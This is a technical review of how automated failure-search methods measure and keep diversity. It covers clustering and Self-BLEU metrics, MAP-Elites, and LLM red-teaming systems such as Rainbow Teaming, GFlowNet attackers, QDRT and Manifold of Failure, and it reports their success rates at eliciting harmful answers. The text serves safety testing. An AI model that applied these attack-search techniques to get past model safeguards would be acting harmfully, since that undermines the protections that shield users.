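The average distance between failures can be high even when some are near-copies. If four failures form two pairs of near-copies, with a distance of 0.05 within each pair and 0.45 between the pairs, their average distance is 0.32. Four failures that are all 0.30 apart have a lower average, although none are near-copies. Distance can also miss differences between faults. The two restaurant requests that differ by one word would probably be very close together, even though their faults are different.

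Self-BLEU, the overlap measure from Bayesian red teaming, compares wording instead. BLEU is a score between 0 and 1 for how many words and short phrases of a text also occur in a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for comparing text generators, introduced the idea of scoring each text in a set against all the others and taking the average. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it as

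$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}).$$

A higher score means less variety. Consider three requests of five words each:

- "find an Italian restaurant nearby"
- "find an Italian restaurant downtown"
- "where can we eat pasta"

A simple version of BLEU counts only single words and pairs of words. The request for a restaurant nearby shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs with the others, so its score is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.75}$, or 0.77. The request for a restaurant downtown gets the same score. The pasta request gets 0 because it shares no words with the others. Self-BLEU is the average, 0.52. The pasta request makes the set look varied, even though it means much the same thing.

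Self-BLEU compares each text with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, reaching about a million for 1,000 prompts. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites work that found the measure weak at detecting mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing nearly the same text. A tester would want it to detect this repetition. Scores also depend on the implementation. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) describes a fault in the official program, which compared texts with others from the same set only the first time it ran. With that fault removed, every model scored 1. The corrected program may still have been wrong, because the formula also gives 1 if each text stays among its own references.

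### Cells, clusters and entropy

Other measures sort the failures into groups and count the groups. In an archive, the tester defines the groups in advance as cells of a grid. Four ranges of car speed and three of pedestrian speed give 12 cells, and a search that finds failures in three of them has filled 25%. If the car never fails in its two slowest speed ranges, no search can fill more than 50%, so a low figure doesn't always mean a poor search. The grid also doesn't separate failures by anything the tester left out. Within the same speed ranges, failures with pedestrians crossing from the left and from the right go in the same cell, even if the car fails to detect them for different reasons.

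Clustering forms the groups after the search, from features of the failures. Suppose that a program sorts the failures into $k$ clusters and that $n_i$ of one search's failures fall into cluster $i$. The two measures from the SimFusion study are then coverage, the share of clusters with $n_i>0$, and entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Empty clusters add nothing to the sum. $H$ is 0 if all failures are in one cluster and $\log_2 k$ if they are spread evenly over all $k$. Dividing $H$ by $\log_2 k$ gives a percentage of the maximum. Some studies appear to divide by the maximum for only the clusters the search reached, which can give a very different result. The table compares three invented searches that each found 100 failures, sorted into ten clusters.

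| | Search A | Search B | Search C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per cluster | 91 in one, 1 in each of nine | 25 in each of four | 50 in each of two |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Entropy in bits | 0.72 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Entropy, share of maximum for ten clusters | 22% | 60% | 30% |
| Entropy, share of maximum for clusters reached | 22% | 100% | 100% |

Search A has the best coverage but the lowest entropy, lower even than search C, which missed eight of the ten clusters. The last row shows how the surrogate baseline in the SimFusion study could score so high on entropy.

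Search A suits a tester who wants one example of each kind of failure. But nine of its ten clusters contain only one failure each, and a single oracle error could produce such a cluster. Search B provides enough examples of four kinds of failure to look for their causes.

The number of clusters, $k$, also affects the result. With two clusters, almost any search reaches both, while 40 clusters may split one type of crash into several. Xu and colleagues clustered recordings of what the agent did and reported coverage for every $k$ from 2 to 40. Failures found with DreamTest covered the most clusters for almost every value. Their result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of $k$, but the clusters are groups of similar behaviour and may not correspond to causes.

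### A count with a cap

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, propose a measure that rewards both new failure modes and several examples of each. (They are a different group from the researchers who developed ProEval.) If a search finds $K$ modes with $n_k$ failures in mode $k$, its value is

$$U=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(n_k,m).$$

The cap $m$ limits how many failures of each mode count toward the score. With $m=3$, thirty failures of one mode score 3, while six failures spread over four modes (2, 2, 1 and 1) score 6.

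The cap $m$ is the number of examples of each mode that an engineer needs, and it can change which search wins. Searches A and B in the table above both score 12 with $m=3$. With $m=1$, the measure counts modes, and A wins 10 to 4. With $m=10$, B wins 40 to 19.

The score also depends on how failures are grouped. If a clustering program splits the thirty failures of one mode into five clusters of six, their score with $m=3$ rises from 3 to 15 without any new discovery. Huang and colleagues offer the formula as an example of what a search should aim for. They consider it hard to optimise directly, and their own search does not try to.

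### How ProbeLLM groups failures

ProbeLLM looks for questions that a language model answers wrongly. It starts from benchmark questions and builds a tree in which each new question derives from an earlier one. It chooses which question to build on with a formula like ProEval's UCB1 rule, applied to how often the tested model fails on each question's descendants. A language model then writes either a question on a topic unlike those already covered or a close variant of the chosen question. It can search the web and run Python code to check the reference answer.

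After the search, ProbeLLM sorts the failures by the kind of error as well as by subject:

1. For each failure, a language model compares the wrong answer with the reference and describes the error.
2. An embedding model produces one embedding for the question and the error description together.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering program, looks for dense groups of embeddings and labels everything outside them as noise.
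4. For each larger cluster, a language model receives a few typical failures and a few from the edge of the cluster. Each edge case comes with a similar question that the system under test answered correctly. From these, the language model writes a description of the failure mode.

The correct answers in step 4 help set the limits of a failure mode. If a model fails at additions that require carrying a digit but succeeds at similar ones that don't, the failure mode should be described as a problem with carrying rather than with addition in general.

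### What ProbeLLM found

The main experiment covered 12 models, with 100 tests starting from each of five benchmarks. For four of the models, Huang and colleagues compared the clusters with those formed from the models' failures on the benchmarks themselves.

| System under test | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
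| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, ProbeLLM and the source it was compared with each had about 240 failures in clusters, so ProbeLLM did not get more clusters just by collecting more failures. Reclustering an equal mix of failures from the two sources produced few clusters that contained failures from both.

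Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds finer and largely new failure modes, but how the questions were written could explain part of this result. Close variants of one question have similar embeddings, so they tend to form a dense group that HDBSCAN reports as a cluster, whereas benchmark questions are usually written to differ from one another. The embeddings also reflect the question's text, so generated and benchmark questions could fall into separate clusters because of their style.

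Across the 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.86). Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cluster count reflects how varied a model's failures are. But every model had the same number of tests, so weaker models produced more failures to cluster, and that alone could explain their higher counts.

Five computer science students checked the clusters. They saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also rated the written descriptions above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. These results show that the clusters are coherent, but not that the failures in a cluster share a cause, because a reader could pick out one arithmetic question from four database questions by subject alone.

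For example, one cluster printed in the paper contains failures at designing databases, such as one for a library. The model stored an author's name in two places, so a later correction could leave the two copies inconsistent. It also wrote validity checks that standard SQL, the usual database language, doesn't allow. ProbeLLM puts both errors in a single failure mode and suggests that the model copied familiar designs without checking the rules. An engineer might well treat them as two faults, since a model could learn the rule about validity checks and still duplicate names.

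HDBSCAN left many failures out of the clusters, labelling between 32% and 51% of cases as noise for the five models with published figures. On Llama-3.1-8B the share was 37%, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR, two earlier methods, though PAIR was designed to find successful attacks, not to map failure modes. A failure mode that appears only once or twice will probably be labelled noise, because a cluster needs several members. It then adds nothing to the cluster count or the capped count, even if it is the most important one the search found.

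The clusters also change with the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues varied the minimum cluster size from 3 to 15, along with a second setting that controls density. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings stayed together in 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the system under test. Huang and colleagues call this stable, but at 55% the average pair was separated, or dropped as noise, in almost half the combinations.

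Repairs could test causes better, as they did for cxxfilt. Huang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of failures and correctly answered questions, which improved accuracy on error-prone questions without reducing it on ordinary ones. Because the training data mixed failures from across the benchmarks, the improvement doesn't show which failures share a cause. Training on part of one cluster at a time would be more informative. If accuracy improved on the rest of that cluster and stayed the same on the others, the cluster's failures would probably share a cause.

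### Species of prompts

Some evolutionary searches sort their candidates into niches, also called *species*, during the run and use these niches to decide which candidates breed. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested how the definition of a species affects a search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. The system under test was Llama 3.1 8B, which also wrote the new prompts. An automatic moderation tool scored each answer from 0 to 1 in one category of harm, and the search cut the score by 15% if the model refused.

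They compared two measures of similarity. One is the embedding distance defined above. The other uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. If $P(p\to q)$ is that model's score for "prompt $p$ implies prompt $q$", the distance is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{P(p\to q)+P(q\to p)}{2}.$$

Two prompts are close only if each implies the other. If the implication scores are 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, the distance is 0.4.

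They combined each measure with two grouping rules. Under the *leader rule*, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the best-scoring member. Under the *density rule*, it joins if it is close enough to a member in a dense part of the species, so a species can grow as a chain. Suppose the limit is 0.10, prompts A and B are 0.08 apart, as are B and C, and A and C are 0.15 apart. The density rule can put all three in one species, but if A is the leader, the leader rule leaves C out.

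The four combinations and a search without species each had ten runs of 2,000 tests. All runs started from the same 50 prompts, and each run with species took about 20 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. The top-50 score is the average score of the 50 best prompts in a run. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

| Similarity | Grouping rule | Top-50 score | Species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts | Species with a prompt scoring at least 0.8 |
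|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4% | 2 |
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 21% | 3 |
| Implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% | 2 |
| Implication | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% | 1 |
| No species | – | 0.60 | – | – | – |

The density rule has the higher median with both similarity measures, but ten runs are too few to establish an advantage. The estimated difference between the rules was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (−0.004 to 0.32). Both intervals include zero. These estimates are not the gaps between the medians in the table. Shelar and Desell give no interval for the comparison with the search without species, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.80 could also be partly due to chance.

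Even a clear difference between the leader rule and the density rule would not isolate the effect of grouping, because the rules also differ in which prompts can become parents. The leader rule moves some prompts into an archive and never breeds from them again, while the density rule has no such archive.

Variety among the top prompts fell during the search in every configuration. Shelar and Desell measured this variety as the average embedding distance between the 50 best prompts, with an embedding model that was not used to form the species. Neither grouping rule consistently slowed the decline, and the intervals for the differences between the two rules again include zero.

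### Why the number of species is a poor measure

The search that used implication and the density rule had a median of two species, one of which held nearly all the grouped prompts, and it tied for the best score. The search with 89 species scored lower. Keeping more species did not consistently make the top prompts more varied either.

The number of different failures depends heavily on how "different" is defined. Before the main experiment, Shelar and Desell used the rules to group a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts into species. The table shows the number of species at different distance limits, with distances measured between embeddings. The density rule's results are for the version in which two close prompts are enough to form a species.

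| Distance limit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader rule | 325 | 356 | 333 | 265 | 196 | 123 |
| Density rule | 237 | 167 | 83 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

The prompts are the same in every column, so the drop from 237 species to one doesn't reflect a change in their variety. At a limit of 0.30, only about 5% of all pairs are close enough to count as similar, but chains of similar prompts connect the whole collection. The leader rule's count rises at first because prompts that were too isolated to belong to any species form new ones as the limit loosens.

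A species can also contain unrelated prompts. With implication and the density rule at the main experiment's settings, 81% of the grouped prompts in the collection were off their species' topic, compared with 1.7% for embeddings and the same rule. Two mixed species may cover more topics than a dozen narrow ones.

The count also leaves out prompts that belong to no species. At the end of the main runs, these made up 32% to 63% of all tested prompts, depending on the configuration. They could still become parents, and some had very high scores. In the search with two species, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9 across the runs, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 shared the topic of one starting prompt. The search that combined embeddings with the density rule had 21 species with a best score above 0.9, and these covered 20 topics. The two searches had the same median top-50 score,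 but the second would give engineers many more kinds of harmful answer to investigate.

Most species contain no serious failure. In the search with 89 species, only two species in a typical run contained a prompt that scored at least 0.8. Counting only those species would be more useful, but the count would still depend on the distance limit.

Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores together with population structure, prompt variety, and coverage of topics or behaviour. Their own topic labels come mainly from the 50 starting prompts, and they caution that the labels do not show whether the answers differ. Prompts on 20 topics may all succeed because of one weakness in the model's safeguards, so a single repair could stop them all.

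## Methods that keep a search spread out

Once a tester has decided which failures count as different, several methods can keep a search from settling on one kind of failure. They change which candidates compete, where parents come from, or what the search rewards. The two-region braking example shows how they work. In that example, mild failures (score 0.6) displace the fast near misses (0.5) that could lead to severe failures (1.0).

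### Changing which candidates compete

*Fitness sharing* acts on selection pressure. It lowers a candidate's score according to how many similar candidates are in the population:

$$f'_i=\frac{f_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{sh}(d_{ij})}, \qquad \mathrm{sh}(d)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between candidates $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the niche radius, beyond which candidates don't affect each other. The sum includes the candidate itself, so it is at least 1. Suppose A and B are mild failures 0.2 apart, C is a fast near miss 1.0 away from both, and $\sigma=0.5$.

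| Candidate | Score | Sum | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

C now wins a tournament against either of the others. A population of 20 containing only copies of A and C would settle near 11 copies of A and 9 of C, where the two shared scores are almost equal. But the niche radius has to suit the problem. With $\sigma=10$, all three candidates count as neighbours. The shared scores of A and C become 0.21 and 0.18, so the mild failures win again.

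*Crowding* changes the rule for replacement, not the scores. A new candidate competes only with the existing candidate most like it, often its own parent, and replaces it if it scores higher. A new mild failure at low speed can therefore replace another slow drive but not a near miss at 19 m/s. Crowding also reduces drift, because a candidate no longer disappears just because the algorithm happened not to draw it as a parent. It keeps candidates in the regions that the population already occupies but does little to find new ones.

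NSGA-II also favours candidates with few close neighbours, but it measures closeness by comparing their scores. It therefore treats two collisions with the same distance and impact speed as identical, even if the car braked in only one of them. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a spread of trade-offs among objectives and a spread of behaviours.

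A search with *species* gives each group of similar candidates a share of the places in the population, and usually lets candidates breed only within their group. If fast drives have 5 of the 20 places, mild failures can fill at most 15. Breeding within a group also avoids pairing a fast car with a starting distance that suits a slow one. The protection depends on the grouping rule, as Shelar and Desell found when nearly all the grouped prompts ended up in one species.

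### Islands and restarts

An island search divides the population into several smaller ones, called islands, that breed separately. Occasional *migration* copies a few candidates from one island to another. Each island loses variety faster than one large population would. With tournaments of two, the best candidate takes over an island of five in about three generations, compared with six for a population of 20. But the islands can settle on different candidates, so takeover and drift do less damage to the search as a whole.

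In the two-region example, a population of 20 random drives has an 8% chance of containing a fast near miss and no mild failure. If the tester divides the same 20 drives among four islands, the chance that at least one island contains a fast near miss and no mild failure is 47%. On that island the near misses can multiply until mutation or migration brings in a mild failure. The islands would behave much like one population if drives migrated every generation, and would be four small separate searches if drives never migrated.

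A restart discards the converged population and begins again from random inputs. It works whatever caused the convergence, including drift that has eliminated a value from the whole population. To keep the new run from settling on the same mild failures, the tester can lower the scores of inputs close to earlier failures. A partial restart replaces only some of the candidates, as the repopulation step in the later version of *STELLAR* does.

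A milder remedy is to raise the mutation rate when scores stop improving, which addresses mutation steps that are too short. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, list this among the common ways to promote diversity, but say that searches using such methods still tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions.

### Novelty search

*Novelty search* ignores the score when it chooses parents and selects candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. A common measure is the average distance to the $k$ most similar earlier tests:

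$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(b(x),b(x_i)\big).$$

Here $b(x)$ describes the behaviour in test $x$. Suppose it is the car's speed at its closest approach to the pedestrian, and that earlier tests gave 5, 6 and 7 m/s. With $k=3$, a drive at 6.5 m/s has a novelty of 0.8 and a drive at 13 m/s has a novelty of 7. The search breeds from the faster drive, even though that drive may have scored lower than every mild failure. The search can therefore cross the harmless drives between 8 and 18 m/s, which a search guided by scores could not cross in small steps.

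Mouret and Clune report that novelty search can do better than score-driven search on such deceptive problems, but works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. It also uses tests on every new way of driving safely. For example, stopping 5, 15 or 40 metres short of the pedestrian counts as three different behaviours, but none of them brings the tester closer to finding a collision.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

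MAP-Elites, the method that Mouret and Clune introduce in their paper, uses both scores and differences. The tester chooses a few features and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. Each cell holds at most one test, the highest-scoring one so far with those features, called the *elite*. The grid serves as both archive and population. After a batch of random tests to start with, the search repeats five steps:

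1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Mutate the parent or combine it with another elite.
3. Run the new input and record its score and features.
4. Find the cell that matches those features.
5. Store the new test if the cell is empty or the test scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

For the braking example, suppose the features are the car's starting speed and whether it braked before its closest approach. After some random drives, the six cells contain elites with these scores:

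| | Under 8 m/s | 8–15 m/s | Over 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Did not brake | 0.45 | empty | empty |

The next three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Parent | Mutation | Result of the test | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 15 m/s, braked (0.50) | Pedestrian starts 4 m closer | No braking, score 0.40 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Under 8 m/s, braked (0.60) | Pedestrian walks faster | Braking, score 0.30 | None, because the occupant has 0.60 |
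| 3 | Over 15 m/s, did not brake (0.40) | Pedestrian walks slightly slower | Late braking and a severe collision, score 1.00 | Replaces the near miss with 0.50 |

The drive from round 1 scored lower than three of the four elites and would have lost most tournaments. On the grid, it became a parent and led to the severe failure, which belongs in a different cell. Mouret and Clune call this *goal switching*. They cite an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites found higher-scoring elites than a separate search for each cell did.

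No candidate can take over the population, because its copies all compete for the same cell. Parent selection also ignores the score, so weak cells get as many offspring as strong ones. With all six cells occupied, about 167 of every 1,000 tests would be mutations from the cell for fast drives that braked. If that cell holds a near miss, and each mutated near miss again has a 2% chance of becoming a severe failure, the search has a 97% chance of finding one, compared with about 20% under tournament selection. On a full grid of 625 cells, however, each elite would become a parent fewer than two times in 1,000 tests on average.

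Mouret and Clune also claim that MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than ordinary optimisation, because it explores more. But they published the paper as a preliminary draft and said they would redo all the experiments.

### Which failures a grid can tell apart

The choice of features determines which failures the search keeps. Suppose the braking software detects running pedestrians too late and also underestimates the stopping distance when a pedestrian is walking. Both faults cause collisions in which the car starts above 15 m/s and brakes too late, so the collisions fall in the same cell of the small grid. The search keeps one collision and never uses the other to generate new tests.

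A grid with the pedestrian's speed in place of braking would separate the two faults, but a drive in which the car brakes too late would then compete for a cell with one in which it never brakes. A grid with all three features keeps these drives apart and has 12 cells. Each further feature with two ranges doubles that number. Mouret and Clune describe a version that starts with large cells and subdivides them during the search. A tester can also store every test, as *STELLAR* does, and look through the failures discarded from the grid afterwards.

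Features also differ in whether the tester can set them directly. The tester can set the car's starting speed but has to run a test to learn whether the car brakes. Mouret and Clune note that if testers could set all the features directly, they could search the grid exhaustively and would not need MAP-Elites. Because they can't, an empty cell may mean either that no input has those features or that the search failed to find one.

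Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), used a grid to test a trained agent that plays simulated football. The grid divided the ball's position into 160 cells and had a further dimension for several reference players. The score was regret, roughly how much better the reference player did than the tested agent in the same situation. Such a grid shows where on the pitch the agent is weak, but not what kind of mistake it makes there.

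Filling a grid takes many tests. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, proposes a version of MAP-Elites that needs fewer, based on the idea that high-scoring solutions have much in common even when they behave differently. If so, the elites probably lie close together in the input space, and an archive of varied failures may contain rather similar inputs. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) saves tests by combining MAP-Elites with a surrogate model. The fixed cells of MAP-Elites make it easy to choose varied samples for training the surrogate.

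### Rainbow Teaming

MAP-Elites came to the red teaming of language models with the work of Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid crosses ten categories of risk, such as fraud, with ten styles of attack, such as role play, so the archive holds up to 100 prompts. The search differs from plain MAP-Elites in three ways:

- It chooses the destination cell before the mutation, and prefers cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model then rewrites the parent prompt twice, once for the new category and once for the new style.
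- It drops a new prompt whose wording is too close to its parent's, as measured by BLEU.
- It compares answers instead of scores. A judge model sees the tested model's answers to the new prompt and to the occupant, and decides which is less safe. It does so several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decides.

Samvelyan and colleagues justify the changes by arguing that a language model left to mutate prompts freely might neglect whole categories, and that a classifier used to sort the results into cells would make mistakes. They also point out that numerical scores on a fixed scale reach their maximum, after which a better prompt can't score higher. But because the search places each rewritten prompt in its destination cell without checking that it fits, a prompt can sit in a cell whose style it lacks. Of the two classifiers that measured success, one checked the risk category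 and neither checked the style.

Each run lasted 2,000 iterations, or about 20 per cell, and the results are averages over three runs. GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the final archives drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The final archive contains the winners from each cell, so the share of all 2,000 tests that failed could be very different. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (83%).

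Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with two simplified versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and ignored the archive, and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both on Llama 2-chat 7B, which supports the idea that an attack from one cell helps the search find attacks for others. They also compared it with PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a prompt for one specified harmful request. On a benchmark of 100 such requests, Rainbow Teaming succeeded more often than PAIR and produced more varied prompts.

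An archive that keeps the best of many results also collects lucky ones. Suppose 20 prompts compete for a cell, and each draws a harmful answer 20% of the time. If each is tested once, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds and becomes the elite, even though it would fail in 80% of repeated tests on average. Having the judge vote repeatedly on the same answer doesn't solve this, because the randomness comes from the tested model. Dong and colleagues point to versions of quality-diversity search designed for uncertain scores.

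### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A tester can also train an attacker model to be varied. Instead of maximising the reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, a *GFlowNet* (short for generative flow network) should write each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x').$$

If an attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward, and two prompts have rewards of 0.95 and 0.85 while all others earn nothing, it should use the two 53% and 47% of the time. But a real language contains a vast number of weak prompts, and an attacker that samples this way would spend much of its time on them. Training can counter this by sharpening the reward, for example by raising it to a power. With a power of 10, the better of the two prompts gets 75% of the attempts. With a power of 100, the weaker one appears about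 once in 68,000 attempts, so the variety is lost again.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applies GFlowNets to red teaming and finds that training can be overly sensitive to how peaked the reward is. The paper therefore adds a second stage that trains the attacker to imitate the high-reward prompts collected during the first.

The quantity $Z$ is another source of trouble. It is a sum over all possible prompts, so training has to estimate it. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which noisy rewards make worse. Their version compares prompts in pairs. Since

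$$\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}=\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)},$$

$Z$ cancels out, so training no longer needs it. The method also adds a mask against noisy rewards and a term that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet spreads its attempts over prompts rather than failure modes. If one trick has 100 times as many effective wordings as another, the GFlowNet will use it 100 times as often, and a short run may never include the rarer trick.

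### Several specialised attackers

Wang and colleagues build on GFlowNets in QDRT and make the cells of a grid part of the training. Their attackers are copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model. Training has five parts:

1. Label each prompt in a starting collection with its risk category and attack style, and teach the attacker to write such prompts on request.
2. Make four copies of the attacker and divide the 11 styles among them.
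3. Ask an attacker for a prompt with a category $c$ and one of its own styles $s$, and reward it for a harmful answer only as far as the prompt fits the request.
4. Store the prompts in a buffer with separate space for each cell, so that a common kind of attack can't push out a rare one. About half of the training steps reuse stored prompts.
5. After every 400 of the 5,000 steps, check which styles each attacker produces most, and reassign the styles to match.

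The reward in the third part is a product:

$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_y\left[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\right].$$

The reward is the product of the judges' probability that the category is right, their probability that the style is right, and the harm score of the answer $y$. If an attacker is asked for slang but repeats its usual role play, a style probability of 0.1 reduces the reward to 0.09, even with a harm score of 0.9 and a category probability of 1. Repeating one trick is therefore no longer the best strategy under the training objective.

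The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled for three systems under test. All rows except the first two show averages over five runs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reinforcement learning, no labels | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Attacker before reinforcement learning, with labels | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
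| Ruby Teaming, an extension of it with a memory | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues report a 27.63% relative improvement over GFlowNets, or about 21 percentage points. REINFORCE slightly reduced the attacker's coverage from its level before reinforcement learning, which fits the view that this training narrows an attacker. The second row shows how much the labels contribute, since an attacker that had only learned to write prompts on request filled at least as many cells as the fully trained GFlowNets.

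QDRT's attacks are more widely spread than those of GFlowNets but not much stronger on average. Wang and colleagues also report the *QD-Score*, the sum of the harm scores over all filled cells, which was 102.2 for QDRT on Llama and 80.2 for GFlowNets. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.7 for both. QDRT's average is slightly lower on Gemma (0.62 against 0.67) and slightly higher on Qwen (0.86 against 0.82).

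The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair because the methods started from different prompts. The trained attackers learned from prompts that PAIR had already improved, which covered 32% to 37% of the cells, while Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from the raw prompts, which covered 11% to 13%. The experiments also don't show that using several attackers helps. On Gemma, two attackers filled 96% of the cells and eight filled 98%, and the published comparison doesn't include a single attacker with the same rewards.

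The same judge rewarded styles and decided which cells were full, so the attackers could have learned its quirks. To check for this, Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the styles afterwards. QDRT's QD-Score fell by 2% to 10%, but QDRT still led on all three systems. It took about 48 hours to train, compared with 112 for REINFORCE and GFlowNets, because its four attackers can train in parallel.

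### Mapping three models with 15,000 queries each

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, use MAP-Elites to map where a model fails and where it doesn't. Their grid has 625 cells, with 25 ranges for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and 25 for how much authority the writer claims. A language model places every prompt on both axes. Two judge models score the answer for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten becomes the prompt's score.

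Every method had a budget of 15,000 queries per model. The table gives the share of cells that each method filled and, in brackets, the number of cells with a score above 0.5. TAP, which is related to PAIR, explores several lines of refinement as a tree and prunes the weak ones.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5.3% (30) | 0.8% (3) | 5.0% (0) |
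| TAP | 41.8% (255) | 25.6% (68) | 30.1% (0) |
| PAIR | 61.4% (291) | 63.2% (73) | 58.6% (0) |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% (370) | 36.3% (146) | 72.3% (0) |

(A fifth method, GCG, has contradictory figures for Llama-3-8B, with 45 filled cells but 173 high-scoring ones.)

A method that varies the two features tends to get higher coverage, whether or not its prompts succeed. MAP-Elites should therefore have an advantage, because half of its mutations deliberately move a prompt along one of the axes. PAIR and TAP don't use the grid, and the researchers sorted their prompts into cells afterwards. Yet on Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled only 394 cells to PAIR's 384. With one figure per method and no measure of how much repeated runs vary, this gap is not evidence that the two methods differ in coverage.

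Counting high-scoring cells favours a method that keeps improving the prompts in each cell. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells, 18% of them with scores above 0.5, while MAP-Elites filled 227, 64% of them above 0.5. A tester who wants examples of failure in many styles gets about twice as many from MAP-Elites. Munshi and colleagues conclude that MAP-Elites concentrates on the most informative regions, but low-scoring cells are informative too. PAIR's best prompt scored 0.5 or below for 322 combinations of features, and a map of the model's behaviour should include those as well.

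The QD-Score combines the two measures and can mislead. It is 213 for GPT-5-Mini and 166 for GPT-OSS-20B, although MAP-Elites found no high-scoring cells in the first model and 146 in the second. GPT-5-Mini's total is higher because it has many moderate scores, which average 0.47. All three search methods also peaked at exactly 0.50 on that model. Munshi and colleagues take this ceiling as a sign of strong safeguards, but it may instead reflect how the judges score harmless answers or refusals. No human raters checked the scores.

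The random baseline is too weak to show what the archive contributes. Munshi and colleagues describe it only as randomly generated prompts. If 15,000 prompts fell evenly over the grid, they would almost certainly fill all 625 cells, but the baseline prompts filled only 33 cells for Llama-3-8B and five for GPT-OSS-20B. The generator evidently wrote similar requests repeatedly. It is also strange that the two models differ, because a prompt's position depends only on its text. A minimum score for entering the archive could explain the difference, in which case coverage would partly measure how easily a model fails.

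Munshi and colleagues use the same random results to show what happens without MAP-Elites, and attribute the drop in coverage to the missing archive. But the random prompts also lacked the mutations that move a prompt along the axes. A better baseline would apply the same mutations to the same 100 starting prompts and choose parents without a grid.

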